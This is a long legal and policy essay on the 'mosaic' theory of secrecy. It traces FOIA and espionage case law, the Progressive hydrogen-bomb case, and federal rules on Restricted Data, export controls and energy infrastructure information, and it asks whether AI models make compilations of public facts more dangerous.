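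Under this rule, an agency in a mosaic case may count a newspaper article among the pieces an adversary would use, but the requester can't use the same article to show that the information is already public. The agency can answer that an official record confirms what a newspaper only alleges. That is a fair point, but its officials should then describe the harm that confirmation would cause.

### What a checkable claim contains

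A judge can test a mosaic argument only if the agency identifies the other pieces, the inference that someone would draw from them, the adversary who would draw it, and the harm that would follow. Suppose the Army publishes the number of missiles it buys each year. Its lawyers could then defend the refusal in either of these ways:

| Part of the claim | Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
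|---|---|---|
| Other pieces | Other available information | The published missile purchases, and the lease date in Harrowby's annual report |
| Inference | The records could reveal sensitive matters | Deliveries match missiles bought, so Harrowby makes every housing, and supply may stop in June |
| Adversary | Hostile actors | A foreign intelligence service that follows American missile purchases |
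| Harm | Damage to national security | That government could time a crisis for the months when the Army cannot replace missiles |

The judge can test the specific version by adding up the deliveries and comparing them with the purchases. If the Army has already named Harrowby as its only supplier in a contract notice, the records reveal little more. If the inference depends on the quantities, the Army could release the dates alone. In the notation used earlier, where A is everything already released and x is the new record, the Army has to show that D(A + x) − D(A) is greater than zero, which it cannot do without describing A.

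The FBI met this standard in a case brought by Ryan Shapiro, a doctoral student at MIT (Linhorst, 2017, *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules*). Shapiro had filed 58 requests about investigations of animal-rights extremists. The FBI answered 42 of them by saying it had no records. FOIA allows that answer even when records exist, if they belong to a narrow class of sensitive law enforcement files. Shapiro then asked for the slips on which FBI staff had noted what their searches found.

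Judge Randolph Moss used an imaginary informant, Mr Jones, to explain the danger of releasing the FBI's search slips, which record what it found when it searched for requested documents. Someone who suspects Jones asks for every document that mentions him, and the FBI replies that it has none. If she can then obtain the search slip and see that the FBI did find documents, she knows that Jones is an informant. Anyone can follow this inference from the slip and the FBI's own reply. The FBI first claimed that it could withhold such slips in every case. Moss rejected that claim as too broad in January 2016, but in March 2017 he let the FBI withhold them case by case.

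Sometimes an agency cannot publicly explain how harmless records add up to a secret without revealing the secret. It may then give the judge a private statement, but only after putting as much as it can on the public record. The requester's lawyer has no right to attend the private session, so the person with the most reason to look for flaws in the agency's argument doesn't hear it.

### Where the deference came from

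In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the government was trying to stop a book rather than withhold a record. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had promised in writing to protect the agency's secrets. The Fourth Circuit ordered him to submit his writing to the CIA before publishing it. The judges reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others. Quist quotes their best-known sentence, which begins "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment". The court also thought judges were poorly equipped to review classification decisions.

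*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) also arose outside FOIA, when opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages. The National Security Agency refused to say whose messages it had obtained. A yes or no about one protester might reveal little, but many such answers could show where the agency directed its attention. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal, writing that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

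The same court extended this reasoning to FOIA in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980). Morton Halperin had asked for the names and fees of private lawyers the CIA had hired. The CIA refused, arguing that an analyst could infer the size and nature of a covert operation from a large legal bill. The judges upheld the refusal and compared each item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names of the people and institutions that did research for MKULTRA, a CIA project on brainwashing and interrogation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Decides Sims* (1985) reports that the case turned on the meaning of "intelligence source" in the statute that lets the agency's director protect sources and methods. The justices ruled unanimously for the CIA. They let the director withhold the names of institutions as well as researchers, since someone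 could use a university's name to identify the researcher who had worked there. They also repeated the sentence from *Marchetti*. According to emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, appeals judges repeated it again in 2010, in the GPS case behind the Fourth Amendment version of the theory.

*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) concerned the names of people the government detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest. The government argued that a full list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was progressing. The trial judge ordered the release of the detainees' and lawyers' names, but the appeals court reversed that order by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the enemy had "capabilities beyond the capacity of the judiciary to explore." Judge David Tatel, who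 dissented, thought his colleagues had accepted a poorly explained argument without testing it.

The reasoning changed from case to case. Marchetti had signed a promise of secrecy, and in *Halkin* the government invoked a privilege that protects state secrets in lawsuits. Neither case arose under a statute that required an agency to release records unless it could justify withholding them. *Halperin* and *Sims* did, but in both the CIA could explain how the harmless fact could reveal the secret. The connection was much vaguer in the detainee case. A list of names might show which members of a group the police had found, but many detainees had no proven link to any group.

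### Report titles and readiness ratings

Three disputes with the Defense Department show that the outcome depends heavily on what a judge chooses to check. Quist discussed them because they were relevant to his argument that officials should not classify mere compilations.

In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), the requester asked for indexes listing the titles of technical reports. The department had published the indexes openly for several years, then began classifying them to hide trends in its research. Some of the reports were secret, but their titles were not. The judge ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. This covered all the titles, so the department released the whole document. The judge treated each entry separately and never decided whether the collection could be secret as a whole.

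In a 1978 case about a similar list, the National Security Council had refused to release the titles of the policy memoranda issued since President Nixon took office in January 1969. A Council official swore that the unclassified titles, taken together, would let a foreign analyst see which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. The titles were dated and in chronological order. The judge upheld the refusal, but left the requester free to ask for any list that gave the unclassified titles in scrambled order. The distinction was sensible because an analyst needs the dates to match a memorandum to a crisis.

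In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), by contrast, the Army won on appeal, although the facts seemed to favor the requester. A newspaper reporter had asked for readiness ratings in four areas for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge ordered their release and pointed out that 168 people could each ask about one unit. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage" and refused the requests.

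The appeals court reversed the decision. Three generals swore that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and the Army argued that the regulation made only the raw data behind them available. The judges said they owed great deference to the Army's interpretation of its own regulation. They also accepted that the full set had an "added factor" of sensitivity, because it revealed the Army's combat potential. Quist found this unconvincing, since a reader could calculate the combat potential from the separate ratings without any added information.

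Quist had the stronger argument, but the Army's fear was reasonable. A full set of ratings would show an enemy where the Army was weakest, even though a single rating would not. The problem was that the Army had promised openness about single units in its regulation but did not intend to keep that promise once people started asking. The case also led the Defense Department to ask for a clearer basis for keeping readiness data secret, which is one reason a later presidential order listed "vulnerabilities or capabilities" as a category of information that officials may classify.

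In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the department again defended the secrecy of its bulletins of technical reports. The trial judge ruled for the department without a trial. The appeals judges accepted that a collection could be secret even if its individual entries were not, but sent the case back with factual questions, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a government catalogue that public libraries held.

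Questions like this one help test a mosaic argument. If most of the entries were in the libraries, an adversary could already assemble most of the collection, and the department would have to explain what the bulletin added. A requester can help answer such a question without a security clearance. In this case, though, raising it did not get the records released. By the time the case returned to the trial judge, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The Committee argued that this proved the department could separate the harmless parts of the old bulletins too, but the judge still refused to order their release.

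### The FBI's Operation Mosaic

In 1982 William Webster, then director of the FBI, published an article saying that the government had tested the idea in "Operation Mosaic". According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, he warned that requesters could expose sources and investigations by combining a released record with records released at other times or with their personal knowledge. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign counterintelligence. A gang member who remembers which four people were at a meeting may recognise an informant in a report even after the FBI has removed every name.

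The U.S. Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) describes Operation Mosaic as a research and public relations effort of the mid-to-late 1970s. The public relations purpose is a reason to be cautious about its results. The judges did not report how many records the testers used, whether they knew the answers in advance, or how many of their inferences were wrong. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much the test proved. Someone who already knows that Jones is an informant will find clues to him in many documents, even though a reader without that knowledge might find equally good clues to ten innocent people.

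Shapiro, the same requester, tried to find the records. The FBI told him that it had none that met his request for a "mosaic study", but also gave him a search slip on which its staff had listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. It said that on closer review the files were either unrelated or lawfully destroyed. In December 2019 the D.C. Circuit found that explanation inadequate. The FBI had not said why it later decided that some files were unrelated, how it knew that others no longer existed, or which of the two reasons applied to the files whose numbers it had blacked out.

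A separate search for the words "Operation Mosaic" had produced five hits. Two concerned human trafficking, and Shapiro did not want them. The FBI said only that the other three contained counterintelligence and organised crime information. Those were the two programmes Webster had singled out, so the judges wanted a better explanation. They sent the case back without deciding whether the FBI had overlooked anything or whether Operation Mosaic had worked. The test remains an official's claim, and outsiders cannot assess its results.

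### Pozen's objection and the government's reply

David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of mosaic arguments in FOIA cases while he was a law student at Yale. He accepts that harmless records can add up to a secret. But in the abstract reproduced by Free Government Information, he objects that agencies use this idea in ways nobody can disprove, which conflicts with FOIA's text and purpose and invites abuse. He wants judges to examine mosaic arguments more closely.

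He explained the difficulty in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. The agency says an unknown adversary might use the record in an unknown way, and a requester can hardly prove that no such adversary exists. An official with a weak case for withholding a record therefore has a reason to choose this argument. And if the agency withholds the record, nobody finds out whether its prediction was right.

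Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about public access to courtrooms. After September 2001, the government closed every deportation hearing it considered of special interest, without assessing the risk in each one. The judges upheld the closures and, summarising the government's position, said they could not see the mosaic. Pozen asked why judges should be less able to see it than anyone else. By his count, requesters had defeated the mosaic argument in only one FOIA case. He presumably left out the 1976 titles case because the judge did not rule on that argument.

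The exception was *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that let agents delay notifying the person searched. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt, but a national total would not show a suspect whether agents had searched his home. The judge considered what adversaries could learn from the numbers, found the government's argument too weak, and ordered the statistics released.

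The government replies that only its own officials can see "the whole picture" and weigh the many factors that determine whether a disclosure would do damage. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that judges have given little or no weight to outside opinions, including those of a retired admiral and a former ambassador who had written some of the records in dispute. Judges have good reason to be cautious, because a former ambassador may not know that a source he met in 1985 is still working for the CIA, or that a foreign service has since obtained the other half of a file.

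But the reply applies better to some parts of a claim than to others. Officials usually know more than a judge about an adversary's abilities and the likely damage. They have no such advantage in finding out what a public library holds, or in judging whether a conclusion follows from the facts offered to support it. Pozen similarly says that judges should defer to officials but not abdicate.

Officials also don't always know what a requester already has. In *Weatherhead v. United States*, the State Department said that releasing a letter from the British Home Office would harm foreign relations. The trial judge read the letter in private and agreed, but the Ninth Circuit ordered its release. While the government was appealing to the Supreme Court, the requester revealed that he already had another letter on the same subject from a British consul, which the officials had not known about. The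 State Department told the British government, which dropped its objection, and the letter was released. The Supreme Court then vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling, so the case is not a precedent, though it is still a useful warning.

Agencies kept making the mosaic argument after Pozen's study. Charles Davis, who had studied government secrecy for twenty years, told Defense Media Network in about 2011 that a range of agencies were using the argument more and more often.

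### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Courts still often defer to agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Turse v. DOD* (2025) summarises a February 2025 ruling in which Judge Amit Mehta accepted officials' predictions of harm to national security. The requester had offered no evidence against those predictions, and Mehta declined to read the documents himself.

Ten months later, in *Long v. ICE* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the same judge ordered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to release part of what it had tried to protect with a mosaic argument. Susan Long and David Burnham had asked for the documentation of two databases: the names of tables and fields, the meanings of codes, and the plan showing how the tables connect. They did not ask for anyone's personal file. ICE argued that hackers could use the documentation to navigate the system and alter or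 delete records of arrests and detentions.

Mehta had held an evidentiary hearing, which is unusual in FOIA cases. He concluded in 2020 that the full set would give an intruder a "thieves' map", but that the danger came mainly from details of how the data fit together. He told ICE to separate those details from the rest. For example, each lawyer in the database has an identification number, which appears beside the lawyer's name in one table and beside each case in another. Someone who knows that this field links the two tables knows a small part of how the data fit together.

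In December 2025 the judge let ICE withhold definitions that described such links, but ordered it to release plain-English versions of the field names, such as "Attorney ID". ICE's witness had testified that the agency regularly released such translations to reduce the security risk, and in 2023 it had given the requesters a spreadsheet containing several that it now seemed to be withholding. ICE also appeared to have blacked out the initials of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which no longer exists. ICE could have explained its reasons to the judge in private but had not. This was the fourth time it had failed to justify everything it withheld.

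Judge Cobb made a similar distinction in August 2026. The journalist Mosi Secret had asked the FBI for records about Darren Seals, an activist from Ferguson, Missouri, who was shot dead in 2016. According to LAW.co, Cobb read ten sample pages privately. The FBI had blacked out the address where Seals's body was found, although it appeared in a police report that the FBI had filed with the court. She ordered the release of that address and the names of local agencies and the FBI division involved, and told the FBI to check its other records for similar mistakes.

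Cobb released the separate items but let the FBI withhold the connections it had drawn between people, groups and investigations, which classification policy calls associations. Secret argued that the public already knew about the FBI's interest in what it called black identity extremists. Cobb replied that the general interest was public, but how the FBI moved from one investigation to another was not.

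It remains hard to predict whether courts will let agencies withhold statistics. FOIA Advisor reports that in *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* a judge let the FBI withhold the total it had paid Twitter in each quarter from 2016 to 2023 for handling legal requests, although the public already knew that the requests existed. A suspect could learn little about his own account from a quarterly total, much as he could learn little about his home from the warrant statistics in *Gerstein*, but the requester in *Gerstein* won access to those statistics.

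The clearest difference between Mehta's two rulings was the evidence. In the later one, Long and Burnham could quote the agency's witness and produce records it had released earlier, so Mehta had more to go on than an official's prediction and a requester's doubts about it. But their lawsuit began in 2014, and few reporters can spend eleven years collecting evidence that contradicts an agency's claims.

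### Whether AI strengthens the argument

Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, thinks language models make released records more dangerous. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) points out that these models learn patterns in text and predict what is likely to come next, which is close to guessing a redacted word. The surrounding sentences provide context, and the size of the black box over the redaction shows roughly how long the missing text is.

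An adversary could train a model on leaked, stolen and officially released American documents. The model might learn habits that officials do not know they have, such as the adjectives they tend to use about one kind of technology. A document released with redactions and later in full would be especially valuable, because the full text would reveal which of the model's guesses were right. The model could also search far more pages than a small team of analysts could. Most of its guesses might be wrong, but the analysts would need only a few good ones.

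Klein presents his argument as a prediction, and it is an informed one, but he doesn't report a case in which a model recovered a secret this way. Models have improved enormously since he wrote in August 2024, so there is now much less reason to doubt their skill. An adversary still has to work out which of several plausible answers is true. If a model suggests "Jordan", "Egypt" and "Morocco" for a blacked-out country, the search is narrower, but the analyst still doesn't know which ally was involved.

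Long and Burnham provided better evidence that people can reconstruct redacted text, and their method did not depend on AI. They compared ICE's redacted pages with documents it had released elsewhere and worked out what several black boxes probably hid, including the acronym of one part of the database. ICE would not confirm their answers, but Mehta found some convincing enough to require an explanation and agreed that the acronym could reveal a link. The comparison that Klein fears is therefore practical, at least for short labels when a matching document exists. A program could make thousands of such comparisons, but that does not show it could discover an unknown covert operation from scattered budget figures.

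Klein opposes a large cut in what the government releases, because he thinks the loss of public trust would do too much harm. He suggests that new reports use short descriptions in square brackets instead of black boxes, as two Canadian oversight bodies do, so that readers can't use the length of the missing text as a clue. He also wants agencies to test proposed releases by having models try to infer what is missing.

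That test could help judges too, because it could disprove part of a mosaic argument. The Army could give a model everything public about Harrowby and ask it when missile production might stop, then add the delivery records and ask again. The people running the test should not know the answer the Army fears, and they should repeat the test with harmless records to see how often it produces a false alarm. If the answer improves only with the delivery records, the Army has evidence that they matter. If the model names June and the only supplier without them, the Army can claim to be protecting little more than official confirmation.

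A negative result would prove less than a positive one, because a foreign service may have stolen documents that the testers lack, and it can keep today's release until it has a better model. Klein is right that this makes disclosure harder to judge, since nobody can take a record back. But if judges accepted the possibility of a better model as proof of harm, an agency could use it to withhold any record, and Pozen's objection would be stronger than it was in 2005. The Army should at least have to say what the future model would infer from the delivery dates, and which other records it would combine them with.

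## Separating general knowledge from restricted detail in public information

Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, covers only government information, so it usually doesn't apply to an outsider who combines public facts.

This limit matters more for AI than anything else in the order. Suppose someone types the analyst's five facts into a commercial chatbot, and it replies that the plant will probably close in June. Officials cannot classify that reply, even if it matches the Army engineer's table. If the Army had paid the developer for the analysis, they could, because the developer would have produced it for the government. They could also enforce a promise of secrecy, as the CIA did with Victor Marchetti. Without such a contract or promise, they would need a different law.

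### Open facts sent to a foreign power

The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes anyone who gives a foreign government information "relating to the national defense", intending or having reason to believe that the information will harm the United States or help another country. This wording does not mention classification, so the Act might seem to cover a well-made table of public facts.

In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Gorin, a Soviet agent, and Salich, a civilian investigator for Naval Intelligence who had sold him the contents of more than fifty reports. The two men argued that the law was so broad that a jury could convict someone for sending a crop report abroad. The Court answered that prosecutors had to prove bad faith. Where there was "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports that Congress or the military had published, a sender would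 very likely have no reasonable intent to give a foreign government an advantage.

The Heine case tested the point on unofficial sources. Heine was a naturalised American who had managed Ford's business in Germany. When he came home in May 1940, Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. He read magazines, catalogues and technical journals, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and visited the New York World's Fair. He then wrote reports on which planes American factories were building, how many, and where. He posted them to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany.

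A jury convicted Edmund Heine of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act, but the Second Circuit overturned that conviction in *United States v. Heine* (1945). Judge Learned Hand had no doubt that a jury could find Heine was working for the German government. But Heine had relied on sources open to anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" them, and the armed services had never asked aircraft manufacturers to withhold the information. Hand pointed out that the act covered help to friendly countries as well as harm to the United States, so a broad reading would make it a crime to send a railway map to someone in Britain.

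Hand also rejected an argument prosecutors might have made, that Heine's reports were more useful than his sources because he had condensed and arranged the material. He wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the substance of the information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use," a position close to the opposite of the compilation rule.

The Second Circuit upheld Heine's other conviction, for failing to register as the agent of a foreign government. The government could therefore punish him for hiding whom he worked for, but not for the information he had compiled.

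Hand's ruling protects the use of open sources only while officials leave them open. Quist cites a 1978 espionage appeal in which the judges approved a jury instruction with two conditions: the public could lawfully get the information, and the government had made no effort to guard it. The Army could therefore weaken the analyst's position by adding a secrecy clause to Harrowby's contract. The company's managers would then have to keep quiet about the missile housings, but the planning board's minutes would stay on the town's website. Hand was also interpreting a single criminal statute and did not decide what officials may classify.

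### Secrets that nobody in government produced

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category, and it applies whether or not the government owns or produced the data. Lawyers therefore call such information "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government need not show that anyone had previously classified the information or leaked it.

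The Energy Department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), allow only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The official must decide in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision publicly, but need not reveal what it concerns. But the same rules presume that new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the department's director of classification has examined it. A physicist who works out a weapon principle at home could hardly tell from the rules whether it is already classified.

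The director weighs seven considerations, including whether the information is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", whether it would help another country or terrorists to make a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from discussing it. If significant doubt remains, the director must leave it unclassified. The rules also give starting presumptions, many of which fall into pairs:

| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
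|---|---|
| General descriptions of production processes for nuclear material, and the theory behind them | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Generic effects of nuclear weapons | Vulnerabilities of American weapons |
| The time, place and approximate yield of American tests | Yields, capabilities and deployments of specific weapons |
| Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need |
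| Basic science | Properties of materials that are useful mainly for designing weapons |

Most of these pairs separate the general from the specific, but the last does not. A material property is general, since it is the same in every laboratory, but officials presume it secret because of what people would use it for. The rules also cover "functional descriptions" of nuclear explosives, which can describe a whole class of devices without naming a particular one.

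The Energy Department has moved away from the position on compilations that Quist defended as one of its contractors. Its rules keep his distinction between associations and compilations, but they let officials classify a compilation of a large number of unclassified items if the items' "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Quist would not have accepted completeness alone as a reason to classify.

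The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) gave these regulations a conditional expiry date. The rule was to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the department to withdraw it, and the regulations would expire five years after that date unless the Secretary extended them. If they expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still define Restricted Data, but the presumptions in the table would no longer apply.

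### An article about the hydrogen bomb

The government tested its power over private information in 1979. The editors of *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, believed that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile and kept citizens out of an important debate. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote them an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

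In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find everything in the article. The government disputed that. It also argued, according to Judge Robert Warren's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, that even public-domain information could be censored if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

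Warren did not have to rely on that argument, because he found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he did not see in public literature. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the hydrogen bomb, had said much the same under oath. Warren also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. This skill would have protected an analyst under securities law, but it counted against Morland because other readers of the same sources might not have got as far.

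Warren gave the British physicist G. I. Taylor as an example of what a capable person can work out. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He is an imperfect example of an outsider, because he had advised the wartime bomb project and watched that explosion. But his knowledge of physics did let him extract information from the photograph that a casual reader would have missed.

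The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized nation "by-pass blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious damage to press freedom that a later court could repair, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He first offered the parties mediation, then on 26 March issued the injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

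In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction against the article. Its lawyers had learned that officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, which had then been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years. At least one of the reports set out all three of the article's key concepts. Newspapers and magazines had also printed parts of the supposed secret since March. Warren refused the request in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, though he admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He also saw a "distinct and marked difference" between specifying the three concepts in detail and, as the press had done, merely mentioning ideas that might or might not be relevant.

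Then another newspaper in Madison published similar material. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* gives this as the reason the case was dismissed. The magazine printed Morland's article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so the case is weak authority for stopping a publication, or a chatbot, from combining public facts.

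Warren's distinction is sound up to a point, because one accurate explanation helps a weapons programme much more than ten scattered guesses, nine of them wrong. But readers have to know which explanation is accurate, and the government told them when it sued The Progressive. By the magazine's count, more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts had stated at least one of the three concepts, and the government had taken none of them to court. Officials plainly could not sue everyone, but suing only the most accurate author showed the world who that was. The Energy Department's present rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data to comment on suspected classified information in open literature, because a comment can do more damage by "confirming its location, classified nature, or technical accuracy."

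An AI model can assemble an explanation as coherent as Morland's, but no official has confirmed that it is correct. This lack of confirmation offers some protection if models are often wrong about a subject, but less as they improve. A developer who announced that a particular answer had been removed for being too accurate would repeat the government's mistake of confirming the information it wanted to suppress.

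### Principles, designs and locations

Officials have also tried to separate general knowledge from restricted detail in advance, using definitions that a researcher or engineer can apply without a lawsuit. Three of these definitions rely on quite different features of the information.

President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set the policy that federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", in contrast to industrial development, design and production. At the time, Soviet-bloc countries were collecting American technology, and some officials wanted to restrict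 what scientists published. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1982 that open science was only a minor source of the leakage.

If national security requires control, the directive calls for classification. The funding agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the money, and must review its grants periodically. Scientists therefore know at the start whether their work is classified, which is valuable to a student about to spend five years on a project. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) reaffirmed the policy for the armed services.

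The directive allows restrictions imposed by statute. Soon after Reagan signed it, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it left a loophole for new controls. A larger problem is that Reagan's definition of fundamental research depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish that kind of work, and depends little on what they might find. The Federation of American Scientists had raised this problem in the *Progressive* case, when it told Judge Warren that work on recombinant DNA might one day reveal a means of destruction that nobody should publish. Biologists ordinarily publish such work, so it would count as fundamental research until someone made the discovery.

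Export law uses a different test. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control "technical data", the information someone needs to design, make, operate or repair a weapon, such as blueprints and instructions. A person may need a licence to send such data abroad or to show it to a foreigner inside the United States. But the regulations exclude general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", as well as information in the public domain.

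The exporter makes the first decision about what is restricted. An engineer emailing a file to a colleague in Norway must judge whether it contains textbook aerodynamics or the design of a particular missile's fins. She can ask the State Department if she is unsure, and she may face prosecution if she deliberately ignores the rules. For universities, this exclusion works alongside NSDD-189. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) tells staff that the directive is meant to keep fundamental research free of the restrictions on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States.

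"Commonly taught" is a practical test because an engineer can check course catalogues and textbooks. But it measures how familiar a principle is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it could do. What counts as commonly taught also changes as professors add subjects to their courses. And the exclusion covers each principle separately, even though an expert who applies six of them to the same problem may arrive at something very like controlled data.

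The third definition is about physical places. After the attacks of September 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2003), which regulates interstate electricity and gas networks, created a procedure for giving people with a legitimate need access to sensitive records that they could not get under FOIA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines critical energy infrastructure information as "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed facilities. It must also meet four conditions:

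- It relates details about producing, transporting or distributing energy.
- It could be useful to a person planning an attack.
- FOIA exempts it from release.
- It does not "simply give the general location" of the infrastructure.

The CEII Coordinator decides whether a record fits the definition, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*. Excluding location is sensible because a power station is hard to hide and its neighbours need to know where it is. A county map showing the station would stay public, but an engineer's study of how it might fail would be restricted.

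The Coordinator has authority only over the Commission's files, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2017) applies to information that people submit to the Commission or that the Commission generates. This is much the same limit as Obama's. The rule would not cover a graduate student who used county maps to reach the same conclusion as the engineer, because the student would have nothing to submit to the Commission.

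### What outsiders worked out

All these definitions assume that someone who has the general part will not easily obtain the rest. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested that assumption in the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to build a nuclear weapon. The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew no weapons secrets, and asked them to produce a credible design from open literature. Three people took part, usually only two at a time. If they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists sent back the result they could expect.

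The work took about three person-years, from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory judged the design credible. The government released a heavily redacted summary in 2003.

The result is strong evidence against protecting a design by removing specific facts about it. The laboratory had withheld every classified detail, and the physicists calculated what they needed themselves. Their general knowledge was the physics they had learned at university, which Reagan's directive, the export exclusion and the Energy Department's presumptions would all leave open. But the result does not show that two people can build a bomb. They had only a design on paper, without the material or the industry to make it, and it was for an ordinary atomic bomb, not the hydrogen bomb that Morland wrote about. The specialists' answers also gave them information that the open literature could not, and that a real outsider would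 have had to guess or run experiments to find.

Three person-years of work was a modest effort for a government in 1967 but an obstacle for almost anyone else. AI reduces that work most where it consists of reading, calculating and checking.

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, exposed a different weakness when he used public sources to map the fibre-optic cables that carry America's communications and the businesses that depended on them. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2003 that officials and executives he briefed kept suggesting that his dissertation should be classified. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as White House cybersecurity adviser, said that Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and burn it.

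The officials' concern about the danger was reasonable, but if Gorman had compiled the map for himself from records outside the government's control, they had nothing to classify. The university and the newspaper had to settle the matter. At the university's insistence, the *Post* agreed not to print his results. Readers learned that the map existed and roughly what it showed, but not where the weak points were.

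The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could calculate missing details from the laws of physics, but Gorman had to look up the cable locations because they depended on which streets telephone companies had chosen. Once he had enough locations, he used general knowledge of networks to work out which ones mattered. If the cables had carried electricity, each location might have passed the energy regulator's test as a "general location", but the pattern they formed together would not have passed.

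The regulator itself, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, ran into the same problem in March 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on one of its internal studies. The study had concluded that losing nine of the country's roughly 55,000 transmission substations could, in the wrong conditions, black out most of the United States. Anyone can see a substation from the road, but the analysts had worked out which few mattered most, and that knowledge was far more sensitive than any of the locations.

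The newspaper published the number but withheld the list. Cheryl LaFleur, then the Commission's acting head, still criticised the newspaper for publishing sensitive information. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that at least one staff presentation on the subject should have been classified from the time it was created.

The newspaper's choice was reasonable. Voters and power companies could learn from the number that the grid depended on very few sites, which they had good reason to know, and an attacker could not act on it without the list. An attacker could still learn from it that a short list existed and was worth looking for. In Quist's terms, the list was an association between an ordinary place and its importance to the whole grid. The regulator's definition covers the list as "vulnerability" information, but would not have covered the same list if an outside engineer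 had produced it.

### What each line catches and misses

Set against this evidence, each test fails at a different point:

| Test | Who decides | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control | An official with classification authority | The Army's table about Harrowby | The same table in an analyst's notebook or a chatbot's reply |
| Restricted Data | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, for private information | A weapon concept that a private person works out | Anything outside the nuclear field, however dangerous |
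| Fundamental research | The agency paying for it, before the award | Projects that are sensitive from the start | A dangerous result that nobody foresaw |
| Commonly taught principles | The exporter, then the State Department | Blueprints and instructions for weapons | What a skilled person can derive from textbooks |
| Energy infrastructure | The regulator's CEII Coordinator | Detailed designs and vulnerability studies in its files | An outsider's map of many general locations |

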